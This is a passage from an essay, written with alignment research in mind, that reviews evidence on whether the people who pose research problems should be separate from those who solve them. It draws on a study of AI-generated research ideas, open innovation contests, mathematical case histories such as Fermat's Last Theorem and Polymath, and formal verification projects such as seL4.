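The same kind of selection could explain what all three groups found. If scientists form close, overlapping teams for open questions and looser, more specialised ones for routine work, close teams will look more original even if closeness has no effect. Scientists' choice to work closely on open questions would still be mild evidence that closeness helps, because they have some idea of what works for them. But it would be weak grounds for telling a team that already works well at a distance to move into one office.

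### Carrying out someone else's idea

An experiment can avoid selection bias by assigning work at random. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned research ideas to the people who would work on them. They wanted to compare ideas from people with ideas from AI, but their experiment also shows what happens when researchers hand an idea to a stranger.

The ideas came from an earlier study by the same group, and reviewers had already scored them without seeing any results. Some came from researchers in natural language processing and others from an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That model dates from 2024, so the comparison between people and AI is of limited use for judging current systems. All of the ideas proposed new ways of prompting a language model and were kept small enough to finish in three months.

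Si and colleagues then recruited 43 researchers to carry out one idea each. Each participant named preferred topics and received a random idea from them, without knowing whether a human or an AI had produced it. Nineteen got a human idea and 24 got an AI idea. They spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. Fifty-eight reviewers, who also did not know the source of the ideas, then wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects. The average scores per idea, on a scale from 1 to 10, changed as follows.

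| Measure | Human ideas, before and after | AI ideas, before and after | Extra fall for AI ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 | 1.04 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 | 1.84 |
| Expected or actual effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 | 1.83 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 | 1.35 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on every measure. After execution, the AI ideas scored lower than the human ones, but the difference was not statistically significant with 43 projects. It became significant on most measures only when Si and colleagues counted each of the 181 reviews separately, which overstates the evidence because several reviews cover the same project.

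On three of the four measures, the human ideas kept almost exactly the same scores after strangers carried them out. Nobody in the experiment carried out their own idea, so these scores can't show whether the handoff made the results worse. The same ideas might have scored 4.9, or 6, if their authors had carried them out. The experiment compares two sources of ideas when both are handed off to strangers, and does not test a joint arrangement.

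The rules also kept the executors from substantially changing the proposed method, and that freedom is what makes joint work valuable. They could change details of the experiment, such as the dataset, and made about three changes per project, whether the idea came from a person or from the AI. One participant found an idea so vague that they had to invent the method themselves, so Si and colleagues stopped that project and excluded it. This was reasonable because they wanted to test the original ideas, but a solver given such a vague idea would normally go back to the poser or take over the posing.

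The experiment does show that people judge untested ideas poorly. Scores given before and after execution were only weakly correlated in most cases. For AI ideas, the correlation on excitement was moderately negative, so ideas rated more exciting beforehand tended to get lower excitement scores afterward. Reviewers who had only a proposal often assumed that the method would work, but when they had the results, they noticed missing comparisons, unsuitable metrics and high computing costs. A poser who relies on colleagues to approve a problem statement is likely to miss much that the solver will discover.

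The results also hint that posers probably benefit from having solved similar problems, even if they may not have to solve the ones they pose. Six of the 24 AI ideas called for human evaluation, for example by native speakers of several languages, and the executors replaced this with automatic scoring to save time and money. None of the 19 human ideas needed that change. Leaving out those six ideas did not change the main result, so poor planning explains only a small part of the gap. Still, the human posers were researchers who had presumably run experiments of their own, and they were better at proposing work that another person could do in three months.

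A better test of divided work would add a group of researchers who carry out their own ideas, and another who carry out a stranger's idea but can talk to that person every week. Forty-nine people contributed ideas to the earlier study, so a design like this is feasible. It would need to be larger than the actual experiment, where a difference of about one point in novelty was significant with 43 projects, but a half-point drop caused by the handoff could easily have gone undetected.

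### Sending problems to strangers

Some companies have posted their scientific problems online for outsiders to solve. In *Marginality and Problem-Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, Jeppesen and Lakhani (2010) studied 166 such problems, which involved more than 12,000 scientists. The laboratories of 26 firms, in areas such as chemicals, biotechnology and consumer products, posted them between 2001 and 2005 on the website of InnoCentive, a company set up for this purpose. Anyone could choose a problem and submit a solution, and the reviewers did not know who had sent it.

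Solvers were more likely to win the further their own field was from the field of the problem. Women also did significantly better than men. Jeppesen and Lakhani attribute both results to marginality, meaning that people outside a field's established circle bring different perspectives and methods. Of these studies, this one gives the strongest evidence for an arm's-length arrangement, because the successful solvers were often people the firm would never have thought of hiring.

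How far this finding carries over depends on how the problems reached the website. Most of the firms had first tried to solve them in their own laboratories, some for several years. The methods that specialists would try first had therefore often failed already, which gave outsiders an advantage they would not have had at the start. Most problems that insiders could solve never reached the website, so the finding does not show that a chemist is generally a better choice than a biologist for a problem in biology.

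After years of failed attempts, a firm's own scientists also knew what a solution had to do, and could describe this to a stranger and recognise a good answer. In terms of the cost model, the chance of a wrong statement was probably low. A firm that could not yet describe what it wanted had little to post, so the challenges were in effect selected for being easy to state, unlike vague worries about AI. And because a solution won if it met the firm's requirements, the record of winners does not show whether the firm had asked for the right thing.

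The number of scientists also helped, because each challenge had more than 70 on average and the firm needed only one to succeed. An outsider's approach that nearly always fails may still be worth including among 70 attempts. If the firm could hire only one specialist for a single attempt, someone closer to the field may be the safer choice. Organisers of prizes for alignment problems likewise need a problem that strangers can understand, a way to recognise a solution, and enough people who try.

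People seem reluctant to take help from outside a problem's field, even when it is offered. *Essays on Collective Creative Problem-Solving* (Ostrowski, 2022), a doctoral dissertation at Carnegie Mellon University, reports three experiments in which advisers helped people identify and solve problems. Participants chose an adviser from another field over one from the problem's own field 9% of the time. They also rated the outside advisers as less competent and less enjoyable to work with, yet those who had an outside adviser did as well as the others or better. A poser who picks solvers personally will probably pick people with a similar background, and an open call avoids this.

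### How a team settles on a problem

All these studies start with an existing problem or idea. Ostrowski's dissertation also includes a rare look at how research teams choose one. Ostrowski calls a problem *accurate* if solving it would resolve the original concern, and *aligned* if the team has the expertise to solve it. For example, a group of civil engineers hears that the women of a remote village have a long, hard walk to fetch water, and plans a well in the village centre. The engineers could build the well, but the women value the walk because they are not allowed to leave home for any other reason. The problem of building a well is therefore aligned but inaccurate, or, in the language of alignment research, misposed.

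Ostrowski studied a workshop where 28 engineering researchers from four universities looked for a problem to base a grant proposal on, with several million dollars at stake. The organisers put them into four teams of five to eight, balanced by expertise and university, and each team met for an hour by video. Two teams got the prompt "What do we do first?" and worked forward from the present to the ultimate goal. The other two got the prompt "Where do we end up?" and worked back from the goal.

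The order affected how the teams talked. Speaking turns averaged 100 words in teams that started from the present and 52 in teams that started from the goal. In the teams that started from the present, 54% of members were silent for at least half of the meeting, compared with 27% in the other teams. They also often did not respond when a colleague asked them to contribute from their own field. In the teams that started from the goal, people interrupted with questions and connected their own subjects to the discussion.

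One of the two teams that started from the present ran out of time before writing a problem statement. The other team's statement covered six research areas, and the team had expertise in four of them. The two teams that started from the goal wrote statements covering four and five areas, and had expertise in all of them.

The study had two teams on each side, so it is closer to a pair of case studies than to an experiment, and Ostrowski makes no causal claim. One talkative member could account for much of the difference. Ostrowski measured how well each statement matched the team's expertise but had no comparable measure of accuracy, and saw little sign that any team had chosen an inaccurate problem. The workshop also asked only for an important societal problem that autonomous technologies could address, so almost any sensible proposal would have qualified.

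In the goal-first teams, potential solvers helped to pose the problem, and their questions and suggestions moved it towards things they knew how to do. Such a shift is useful when a worry has many reasonable formulations and the team needs one it can solve, but dangerous when only one or two formulations capture the worry. Ostrowski did not follow the teams further, so it is unknown whether the better-matched problems were easier to solve, or whether solving them would have helped anyone.

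## Evidence from mathematics

Mathematicians usually attach a name and a date to a conjecture, and another name and date to its proof. This makes it easier than in laboratory science to see who posed a problem and who solved it, but the record is often oversimplified. Kang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time*, list the Weil conjectures as a problem from 1949 that Pierre Deligne proved in 1973. Both dates are right, but other mathematicians proved parts of the conjectures in between, and one of them changed the problem so much that Deligne's proof depends on his work.

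### Theory-builders and problem-solvers

The distinction between posing and solving problems differs from the one the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers drew between theory-builders and problem-solvers in *The Two Cultures of Mathematics*, though the two are easy to confuse. Theory-builders solve problems to understand mathematics better, while problem-solvers want to understand mathematics so they can solve more problems. The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen, in *Two Cultures*, saw "interesting parallels" between Gowers's contrast and the divide between people who create problems and people who solve them.

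Gowers's distinction between theory-builders and problem-solvers is only weakly parallel to the division between posing problems and solving them. His example of a problem-solver, Paul Erdős, posed an enormous number of problems and solved many. His example of a theory-builder, Michael Atiyah, told an interviewer in 1984 that he practically never began with a problem, and that questions emerged as he learned things and talked to people. Cook's *Problem solvers and theory builders* quotes a passage from *Mathematics without Apologies* saying that even Alexander Grothendieck and Robert Langlands, two of the most ambitious theory-builders, aimed everything they built at specific old problems. Gowers was describing people's priorities, and he thought it ridiculous to claim that anyone does only one kind of work. A group that hires one theory-builder and one problem-solver therefore still has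 to decide who will pose its problems.

Gowers also gives a good reason not to judge a solution only by whether it answers the question. Suppose someone joins every pair of N points with a red or a blue line. Erdős wanted to know how large N can be before some k of the points must have all their connecting lines in one colour. Instead of designing a clever colouring, he chose the colours at random. The expected number of one-coloured groups of k points is then

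C(N, k) · 2^(1 − k(k−1)/2)

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k points from N. If this is less than 1, some colouring must have no such group, and it is less than 1 when N = 2^(k/2). Gowers says that the result is famous because it taught mathematicians to use random choices in all sorts of other problems. A poser who had asked only for a bound on N would have received something much more valuable than the bound, and might not have noticed.

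### The Weil conjectures

The Weil conjectures are about counting the solutions of equations in finite number systems. In arithmetic modulo 5, for example, the only numbers are 0 to 4, and 3 + 4 = 2. The equation y² = x³ + x + 1 has 8 solutions there, or 9 with the "point at infinity" that geometers add. Larger systems with 25, 125 and so on elements contain this one, and in the system with 5^m elements the number of solutions is

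N_m = 1 + 5^m − α^m − β^m

Here α and β are two fixed complex numbers whose product is 5. Since N_1 is 9, their sum must be −3. So α² + β² = 9 − 10 = −1, which gives N_2 = 1 + 25 + 1 = 27 without counting directly.

In 1949 André Weil conjectured that something similar holds for a wide class of equations in any number of variables. A finite list of fixed numbers determines all the counts, the list has a certain symmetry, and each number on it has a predictable size. In the example, α and β both have size √5. Weil had already proved the simplest case, curves like the one above, before he posed the general problem. He also connected the list to the number of holes in a related geometric shape, which suggested that cohomology, the topologist's method for studying holes, might have a counterpart for finite number systems.

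Bernard Dwork took Weil's question as it stood and proved in 1960 that the finite list exists, using methods of his own that did not supply the missing cohomology. Grothendieck, who had learned of the conjectures from Jean-Pierre Serre in the language of cohomology, replaced Weil's question with the larger one of how to build the missing theory. By the mid-1960s he and his collaborators had built it and used it to prove everything except the claim about sizes. Grothendieck then restated that claim too, proposing a set of "standard conjectures" about geometry in general from which it would follow.

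Deligne, a former student of Grothendieck, proved the claim about sizes in 1973 without proving the standard conjectures. He combined Grothendieck's cohomology with an idea that Robert Rankin had introduced in the 1930s to study modular forms, which are highly symmetric functions. The proof also settled a conjecture Srinivasa Ramanujan had made about modular forms in 1916, because Deligne had shown a few years earlier that it would follow from the claim about sizes.

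Deligne thus answered Weil's question without answering Grothendieck's. The proof depended on the first of Grothendieck's two restatements but did not need the second, and in 1965 it would have been very hard to tell which one would be indispensable. Passing the problems from one mathematician to another also took far more than a published list. Serre explained the conjectures to Grothendieck in terms he could use, and Deligne learned the new theory from the people who were building it.

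### Fermat's Last Theorem

Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem mostly in secret from 1986 to 1993, but other people had already turned Fermat's problem into the one he solved. Prospect's *Go figure* gives Wiles sole credit for the proof, after seven years of solitary work in an attic.

Pierre de Fermat claimed in about 1637 that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. The statement is precise but gives no hint of where to look for a proof. In 1955 Yutaka Taniyama posed a seemingly unrelated question. He asked, rather loosely, whether elliptic curves all come from modular forms. Elliptic curves are equations like the cubic in the last example, but with ordinary fractions for numbers. His friend Goro Shimura turned the question into an exact conjecture over the following years. In 1967 Weil published evidence for it and specified which modular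 forms to search for a given curve, which made the conjecture much easier to test.

Gerhard Frey connected the two problems in the mid-1980s. If aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ for some prime p of at least 5, then

y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ)

is an elliptic curve, and Frey argued that it would be too strange to come from a modular form. If Taniyama and Shimura were right, there could be no such curve and Fermat's claim would be true. Frey's argument was incomplete. In 1985 Serre stated exactly what was missing, and Kenneth Ribet proved it the next year. Serre posed this step and Ribet solved it, so it is a good example of a divided arrangement that worked quickly once somebody had made the missing statement precise.

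Ribet's result made Fermat's Last Theorem a consequence of Taniyama and Shimura's conjecture, and Wiles set out to prove the conjecture. He also restated it, building on work by Barry Mazur, as the claim that two algebraic structures are identical. One describes everything that looks as if it might come from a modular form, and the other describes everything that does. He limited himself to "semistable" curves because Frey's curve is one of them. Wiles announced a proof in June 1993, but a serious gap emerged during refereeing. He and a former student, Richard Taylor, repaired it in September 1994. Taylor and three others later proved the conjecture for the remaining curves.

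Everyone in the chain after Fermat either posed a new question or changed an old one, including those we remember for solving something. The chain is only limited evidence for working alone. Wiles began his seven years after his target had been stated exactly, and the error in his proof went unnoticed until other people read it. Gowers warns that someone who spends years alone on a problem may find that nobody thinks it significant any more, unless it is very famous. Wiles did not face this risk because Fermat's Last Theorem was so famous.

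### The bunkbed conjecture

In 1985 the physicist Pieter Kasteleyn posed a problem about random networks that seems to have an obvious answer. A network of points and links has an identical copy above it, and vertical posts join some of the points to their copies, like a bunk bed. Each link is deleted at random, independently and with the same probability, but all the posts stay. Kasteleyn conjectured that for any two points u and v on the lower bunk, u is at least as likely to remain connected to v as to v's copy on the upper bunk.

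Mathematicians proved the bunkbed conjecture for several kinds of network, but it is false in general. Gladkov, Pak and Zimin (2025), in *The bunkbed conjecture is false*, constructed a counterexample with 7,222 points and 14,442 links. They started from a 2024 version of the problem in which Lawrence Hollom allowed links that join three points at once. Hollom had found a network of ten points and six such links in which the connection to the other bunk has probability 13/64 and the connection within the same bunk only 12/64.

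Hollom's example does not refute the original conjecture, because no arrangement of ordinary links behaves exactly like a triple link. Gladkov and colleagues proved that an approximate imitation is enough. Each imitation has 1,205 points, three of which it shares with Hollom's ten-point network, so using six of them gives a network of 10 + 6 × 1,202 = 7,222 points.

They had earlier tried to refute the conjecture by computer. They tested every connected network of up to eight points, then used a neural network to search among networks of 20 and 30 points. Every result favoured the conjecture. In the counterexample they later constructed, the two probabilities differ by less than 10^−4,331, so no simulation could have detected the difference.

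Being far removed from Kasteleyn probably helped Gladkov and colleagues, though they do not say so. They had not framed the problem, had nothing to lose by refuting the conjecture, and were willing to spend time attacking a claim that they call intuitively obvious. But distance was not enough, since the people who tried for decades to prove the conjecture were just as far removed from him. Gladkov and colleagues also note that failed attempts to test it remain "largely unreported". This is a real drawback of working at a distance from the person who posed the problem, because each newcomer may repeat the same searches.

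The refutation also didn't settle Kasteleyn's original question, which was whether two points on a regular grid are less likely to be connected the further apart they are. The bunkbed conjecture would have implied that they are. Gladkov and colleagues report that this is still unknown, and suggest studying the conjecture for networks that resemble grids. Kasteleyn's general statement was natural, but it covered far more networks than the grid question needed, and it failed on one that looks nothing like a grid.

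### Polymath

In January 2009 Gowers proposed on his blog that a large group of mathematicians try to solve a problem together in public. Nielsen reproduces much of the proposal in *Is massively collaborative mathematics possible?* Gowers wanted to know whether a crowd could solve a problem that doesn't split naturally into thousands of small jobs. He was not interested in problems that do, because people already knew how to share those out.

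For the first project, Polymath1, Gowers chose the density Hales–Jewett theorem. Roughly, it states that if a noughts-and-crosses board has enough dimensions, anyone who fills a fixed fraction of its cells must complete a line. Mathematicians had known since 1991 that this was true, but the proof used advanced tools from another field. According to Barany (2010), in *[B]ut this is blog maths and we're free to make up conventions*, Gowers asked for a more elementary proof of a special case, or an explanation of why his approach was unlikely to give one. He posed the problem carefully, specifying in advance what would count as a useful failure. He also described the idea he had already tried and where it had got stuck, then worked on the problem with everybody else.

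Gowers's rules kept the participants in constant contact. They were to post short, half-formed ideas, and not go away for two weeks to work something out unless the others agreed. They could also agree to drop the original problem for a more promising one. Gowers announced a solution within six weeks. Under the cost model, such a group should notice a bad idea very early. Gowers made a similar point to Scientific American (*Project Polymath*, 2010), saying that a line of reasoning that looks promising to one expert is often obviously fruitless to another.

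Polymath1 was therefore a joint arrangement on an unusually large scale, although Scientific American reported that six professional mathematicians did most of the work. *A collaborative path to scientific discovery* (Gargiulo, Castaldo and colleagues, 2021) analysed five Polymath projects that led to publications, each with between 57 and 199 contributors. In four of them, the most active tenth of contributors wrote about 80% of the posts. In the other, the most active fifth did. *Internet Collaboration on Extremely Difficult Problems* (Kloumann, Tan and colleagues) compared the research projects with "mini-polymaths", in which people solved olympiad problems in the same way. Activity was considerably more concentrated in the research projects, where nobody knew whether a solution was within reach.

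Counting posts can understate what the others contributed. *Toward a Comparative Cognitive History* (2012) cites an earlier analysis of Polymath1, which found that almost all contributors provided something influential. Gargiulo and colleagues tried to measure this by scoring each post for innovation:

I = −ξ · log ν

Here ν is the post's similarity to the posts before it and ξ is its similarity to the posts after it, so a post scores highly if it departs from the discussion and the discussion then follows it. The most active members produced more than their share of innovative posts in three projects. The next most active group did so in one project, and occasional visitors in another. But because the score compares lists of mathematical terms, it would miss a new idea expressed in old vocabulary and give a high score to a mere change of subject.

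People outside the conversation also find it hard to see which contributions matter. Kloumann and colleagues asked graduate students in applied mathematics to pick out comments that participants had marked as highlights, and the students did about as well as simple prediction algorithms. If trained readers have this much trouble with a complete written record, a poser who receives only occasional reports from a solver will probably have more.

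Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, who took part in Polymath1 and later ran projects of his own, said in *Strength in numbers* (2014) that projects needing "a genuinely new idea" had not been very successful. *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (2014) describes the eighth project, for example, which set out to understand and improve Yitang Zhang's 2013 proof that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 70 million. The participants reduced this bound to 4,680. James Maynard then found a different method that gave 600, and after he joined the project they reached 246. The group was very good at improving a bound that everyone could see, but the new ideas came from Zhang and Maynard, each working alone.

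### The Equational Theories Project

Tao chose the problem for his Equational Theories Project, which began in September 2024, because it would be easy to divide into parts. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) describes how more than fifty contributors settled 22,028,942 mathematical questions.

The project's questions concern an operation ◇ that combines any two elements of a set into a third. A set with such an operation and no further rules is called a magma. A law is an equation that must hold for all elements, such as x ◇ y = y ◇ x, and each question is whether one law implies another. For example, x = x ◇ y implies x = x ◇ x, because y can equal x. But x ◇ y = y ◇ x doesn't imply x ◇ (y ◇ z) = (x ◇ y) ◇ z, because averaging two numbers satisfies the first law but not the second.

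The 4,694 laws that use the operation at most four times form 4,694 × 4,693 ordered pairs to decide. The idea came from a 2023 MathOverflow question about whether any law lies between two particular ones. Tao broadened the question to all pairs, but he considered only one law at a time. On the project's discussion forum, Tao (2024) explained that this left out many interesting theories but kept the pilot project simple.

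Several features made the work divisible. Every pair has a yes-or-no answer, and a contributor could settle some pairs without understanding how others had settled theirs. The work required little advanced knowledge. The pairs varied widely in difficulty, so a method that failed on the hard ones could still settle thousands of easy ones, and everybody could see how many remained. Strangers did not have to trust one another, because they submitted their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Earlier Lean collaborations such as the Liquid Tensor Experiment had begun with a known proof, but these contributors also had to find the proofs.

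If law A implies law B and B implies C, then A implies C. Because of this and a left–right symmetry, the contributors needed direct proofs for only 10,657 of the 8,178,279 true implications. The organisers proposed tasks, and one contributor claimed each task. Automated theorem provers did much of the routine work. About two dozen of the false implications each needed its own delicate construction to disprove, and the hardest took several months and more than 4,000 lines of Lean. The group finished in April 2025.

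There was practically no chance that any single question was misposed, and the cost model requires this for a divided arrangement to do well. The only serious risk was in choosing the overall goal, which one person had done with the method in mind. The project is therefore strong evidence that strangers can solve a well-divided problem at great scale, but it gives little reason to expect that an important problem will divide in this way.

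Even here the solvers posed new questions. During the project they added the goal of deciding the same implications for finite magmas only, and by December 2025 they had settled all of these except one and its mirror image. They also noticed that the finite magmas obeying one of the laws always seem to have n² or 2n² elements, which nobody had thought to ask about.

Bolan and colleagues regret that automation may have led them to miss more interesting human proofs, since a theorem prover that settles a pair of laws in seconds removes the reason to look for one. For one law, they developed a sophisticated theory before anyone found small counterexamples that made it unnecessary, and they say they would not have found the theory if the counterexamples had come first. The table of answers would have been the same without the theory, so its loss would matter only to a problem-poser who wanted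 to understand the laws as well as classify them. Researchers trying to clarify a concept generally want that kind of understanding too.

### Which problems people remember

The Weil and Fermat problems were worth passing on, and exact enough to pass between people who had never met. Most problems probably have neither quality. Suppose, with invented numbers, that mathematicians pose 2,000 problems, half of them badly. If people remember one in ten of the good problems and one in 200 of the bad ones, 100 good problems and 5 bad ones will be remembered. A historian who studied only the remembered problems would conclude that posers get it right about 95% of the time, when the true figure is 50%.

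Lists of conjectures also leave out most cases in which a mathematician posed a question and then answered it. Someone who answers their own question within a week publishes a theorem, and nobody names the conjecture. A question becomes a famous conjecture only if the person who posed it failed to answer it. Famous conjectures therefore make dividing problem-posing from solving look more common, and more successful, than it is.

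Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, tried to measure how long conjectures wait. They took 144 conjectures from a list on Wikipedia, of which mathematicians had settled 60 by January 2012. A simple model in which each open conjecture has about a 1% chance of being settled in any year fitted reasonably well. The average wait is then 100 years, and the chance of an answer within t years is

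1 − e^(−0.01t)

or 18% after 20 years. If this applied to alignment problems, it would be a strong argument against publishing a list and waiting.

Hisano and Sornette's average time to settle a conjecture almost certainly does not apply to alignment research. They stress that they have little data and that the number of mathematicians has grown enormously, which hides the true distribution. They also think their list omits many conjectures that were settled within a few years or decades, because a conjecture usually has to resist for a long time before anyone records it. These omissions would make the average too long. They dropped another 16 conjectures because they couldn't establish when each was stated or settled. Vague problems that people gradually restated are especially likely to be excluded for this reason, and these most resemble the worries in conceptual alignment research.

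Complete lists of problems would be better evidence, because they include the failures. David Hilbert's 23 problems of 1900 are famous, yet the last is only a call to develop the calculus of variations further, which is too vague for anyone to solve. Polymath also left a public record of what it attempted. Gargiulo and colleagues count fifteen projects after the first, six of which led to a peer-reviewed paper. They studied only projects that reached publication, so we cannot tell from their figures whether the others failed because the problem was too hard, too few people came, or the question was the wrong one.

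## Evidence from formal verification

Strangers could contribute to the Equational Theories Project because a computer checked every step of their proofs. In formal verification, engineers do the same with software. One person writes a specification, a precise statement of what a program must do, and another may write a proof that the program does it. A program called a proof checker then accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic.

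Formal verification separates posing from solving more cleanly than any other arrangement. The poser doesn't have to trust the solver, or even understand the proof, because any proof accepted by a properly working checker proves the stated claim, whoever wrote it. Even so, posers and solvers talked throughout two of the best-known projects.

### The seL4 kernel

The kernel of an operating system has unlimited access to the hardware, so a mistake in it can undermine every program on the machine. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, reported what they believed was the first proof that a complete, general-purpose kernel does what its specification requires. They worked at NICTA, an Australian research institute, and described the kernel at three levels. The scheduler, which decides what the processor runs next, is a good example:

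1. The abstract specification allows the kernel to pick any task that is ready to run, or to leave the processor idle.
2. The executable specification fixes a method, which is to search from the highest priority to the lowest, take the first task that is ready, and idle only if there is none.
3. The code, in the programming language C, carries out this method quickly on real hardware.

The team proved that each level refines the one above, meaning that it does only what the higher level allows. Suppose the lower level can move from state s to state s′, and state σ of the higher level corresponds to s. The higher level must then be able to move from σ to some state σ′ that corresponds to s′. Since the C code refines the executable specification, which refines the abstract one, the C code also refines the abstract specification.

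| Work | Size | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | 4,900 lines | 4 person-months |
| Prototype in the language Haskell | 5,700 lines | about 2 person-years |
| Executable specification, translated from the prototype | 13,000 lines | 3 person-months |
| C code | 8,700 lines | 2 person-months |
| Proof, including libraries | 200,000 lines | about 20 person-years |

About 9 of the 20 person-years went into general tools and libraries, and Klein and colleagues expected a similar proof to take only 6 person-years the next time.

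The Haskell prototype connected kernel designers, who usually start from the hardware and look for speed, with proof engineers, who start from simple models they can reason about. The designers could run ordinary programs on the prototype using simulated hardware. A tool automatically translated the prototype into the language of the proof software, so the designers didn't have to learn that language to write an executable specification. This made their knowledge easier to transfer, or less "sticky" in von Hippel's sense. The prototype also seems to have saved more work than it required, since design and coding took 2.2 person-years in all, compared with about 6 for a similar kernel built by another group.

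The proof engineers wrote the abstract specification and did the first stage of the proof while the designers finished the design, the prototype and the C code. The proof engineers therefore both stated the claim and proved it, but they depended on the designers to know what the kernel should do. This division of labour differs somewhat from the one that the textbook description of formal verification suggests.

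That first stage, from the abstract to the executable specification, led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one. Roughly half of them concerned bugs in the algorithms or the design, such as a missing check on user input. Because of these bugs, a logician working alone from the first draft would have been trying to prove something false. The rest of the changes made the proof easier. The proof engineers discussed changes with the designers, who could predict how each would affect speed, and Klein and colleagues call these discussions essential to finishing in the time available.

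The second stage went more smoothly, taking less than 3 person-years compared with 8 for the first. Student projects and work on a version for other processors had already exposed 16 defects in the C code, and the proof exposed another 144. None of these was a flaw in an algorithm, because the programmers had worked from a detailed specification that the first stage had already tested. Most were typing errors, misreadings or places that someone had forgotten to update. The second stage still led to 78 changes in the specifications, 34 of which added limits that users needed to know about. These results fit the expectation that problem statements go wrong less often as they mature, though seL4 is one project described by its own team.

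Changing the problem after solving it could take little work or a great deal. The team once added a system call that combined several existing ones, and repairing the proof took less than a week. Another change, which let a program reply to a message using a permission that expired after one use, affected less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to verify again, because it broke assumptions that proofs throughout the kernel relied on. A problem-poser who asks for a small change may not know how much work it will take to repair the proof, but the person who wrote the proof can probably tell.

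Klein and colleagues acknowledge that their proof does not guarantee that the specification describes what users expect. For example, a kernel that left the processor idle forever would satisfy the abstract rule for scheduling. The real kernel behaves sensibly because its designers wanted a useful scheduler and wrote the executable specification accordingly. The 2009 proof also assumed that the compiler and hardware worked correctly. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues later extended the proof to the compiled program, so it no longer relied on the compiler being correct, though people still had to choose the right specification.

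### Bugs in verified systems

Verified software may still have bugs. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and found 16 bugs. Each prototype keeps copies of the same data on several computers, and the copies must stay consistent even if one computer crashes or the network loses a message.

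| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A server erased its old backup before saving the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| Specifications and tests | 2 | A test checked a condition that was always true |
| Verification tools | 3 | When the proof software crashed, another tool reported that the program had passed |
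| Verified protocols | 0 | None |

Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol bugs in the verified systems, which is impressive because protocols are notoriously hard to get right and the team spent more than eight months searching, specifically looking for protocol errors. They counted 12 protocol bugs in one year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems. They warn against comparing the totals directly, since the unverified systems are larger and have far more users.

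The number of bugs in so little code is more informative than their location outside the proofs, because bugs that break proved properties have to come from outside the part of a program that a proof covers. The connecting code, specifications and auxiliary tools typically ran to a few hundred lines, while the systems had between 20,000 and 54,000. Nine of the 11 bugs in the connecting code made servers crash or hang.

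Many of these bugs came from false assumptions. Chapar's algorithms relied on a reliable network, for example, but its servers communicated by a method that can lose or duplicate messages. One Verdi bug was in code generated from the verified program. If one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, another ran out of a type of memory while preparing the list of requests the first had missed. The proof was correct, but the claim it proved did not cover memory use.

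The most instructive case for handoffs is IronFleet. When a client gets no reply, it sends its request again, and the server needs to recognise the duplicate. Otherwise a request to add 1 to a counter might add 2. IronFleet's code did recognise duplicates, but its specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. The developers replied that they knew about the omission and that their understanding of "linearizability", the property they had promised, did not include handling duplicates. They added a comment to the code to clarify this. Although the specification was precise, experts disagreed about what the developers had promised because they were relying on the word "linearizability".

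Joint work does not seem to have prevented these mistakes. Each project wrote its own connecting code, so the people who made an assumption worked on the same project as the people who violated it. Fonseca and colleagues suggest that someone other than the author of a specification should write tests for it. They also built a tool that disables parts of a program and runs the verification again. If the damaged program passes, the specification may be too weak. Looking for a misposed problem this way takes little effort and no new proof, but a person still has to decide whether the missing requirement matters.

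### The Liquid Tensor Experiment

Peter Scholze, a mathematician at the University of Bonn, wanted a computer to check a proof of his own. He and Dustin Clausen were proposing to replace topological spaces, the standard way of describing which points are close together, with objects called condensed sets. To show that the new objects could also serve in analysis with real numbers, they needed a theorem of the form

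Extⁱ(M, V) = 0 for all i ≥ 1

Here M is a space of measures and V is a kind of space common in analysis, both treated as condensed objects. Ext¹ records the ways to combine two objects into a larger one, other than putting them side by side, and the higher Ext groups generalize this. The theorem therefore rules out a whole series of complications for M and V.

According to Quanta Magazine's *Proof Assistant Makes Jump to Big-League Math* (2021), Scholze worked out the proof in his head during one week in July 2019. He wrote it down that November but was still not certain it was right. A year later he contacted Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a prominent advocate of Lean, who passed the question to Johan Commelin, a postdoctoral researcher in Freiburg.

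Commelin was keen but worried that he would get little credit. He might spend two years on the check, only for other mathematicians to say they already knew the theorem was true because Scholze had proved it. So he asked Scholze to explain publicly why the work mattered. Scholze responded with *Liquid tensor experiment*, a challenge published on Buzzard's blog on 5 December 2020. He wrote that being 99.9% sure was not enough for a theorem that others would use without reading its proof. He thought nobody else had dared to look at the details, and recalled twice getting full marks for a wrong solution in selection exams for the mathematical olympiad.

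The team began by writing the statement of a central technical theorem in Lean, which Commelin, Buzzard and Adam Topaz had finished by 20 January 2021. In *liquid tensor experiment*, a discussion on the Lean community's forum, Commelin (2021) divided the remaining work into two independent strands. He then posted smaller pieces for volunteers. One volunteer, Bhavik Mehta, recognised Gordan's lemma from his own field and spent a week on it. About a dozen mathematicians contributed in this way.

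Scholze stayed on the forum throughout, answering questions and explaining points of the proof. "He was always within reach," Commelin told Quanta Magazine. On 29 May 2021 Lean verified the part of the proof that Scholze had doubted most. The full theorem took until 14 July 2022, and the Lean community's *Completion of the Liquid Tensor Experiment* (2022) credits him with "continuous mathematical support". So the solvers relied on the poser for a year and a half, even though the theorem was stated precisely and a written proof existed.

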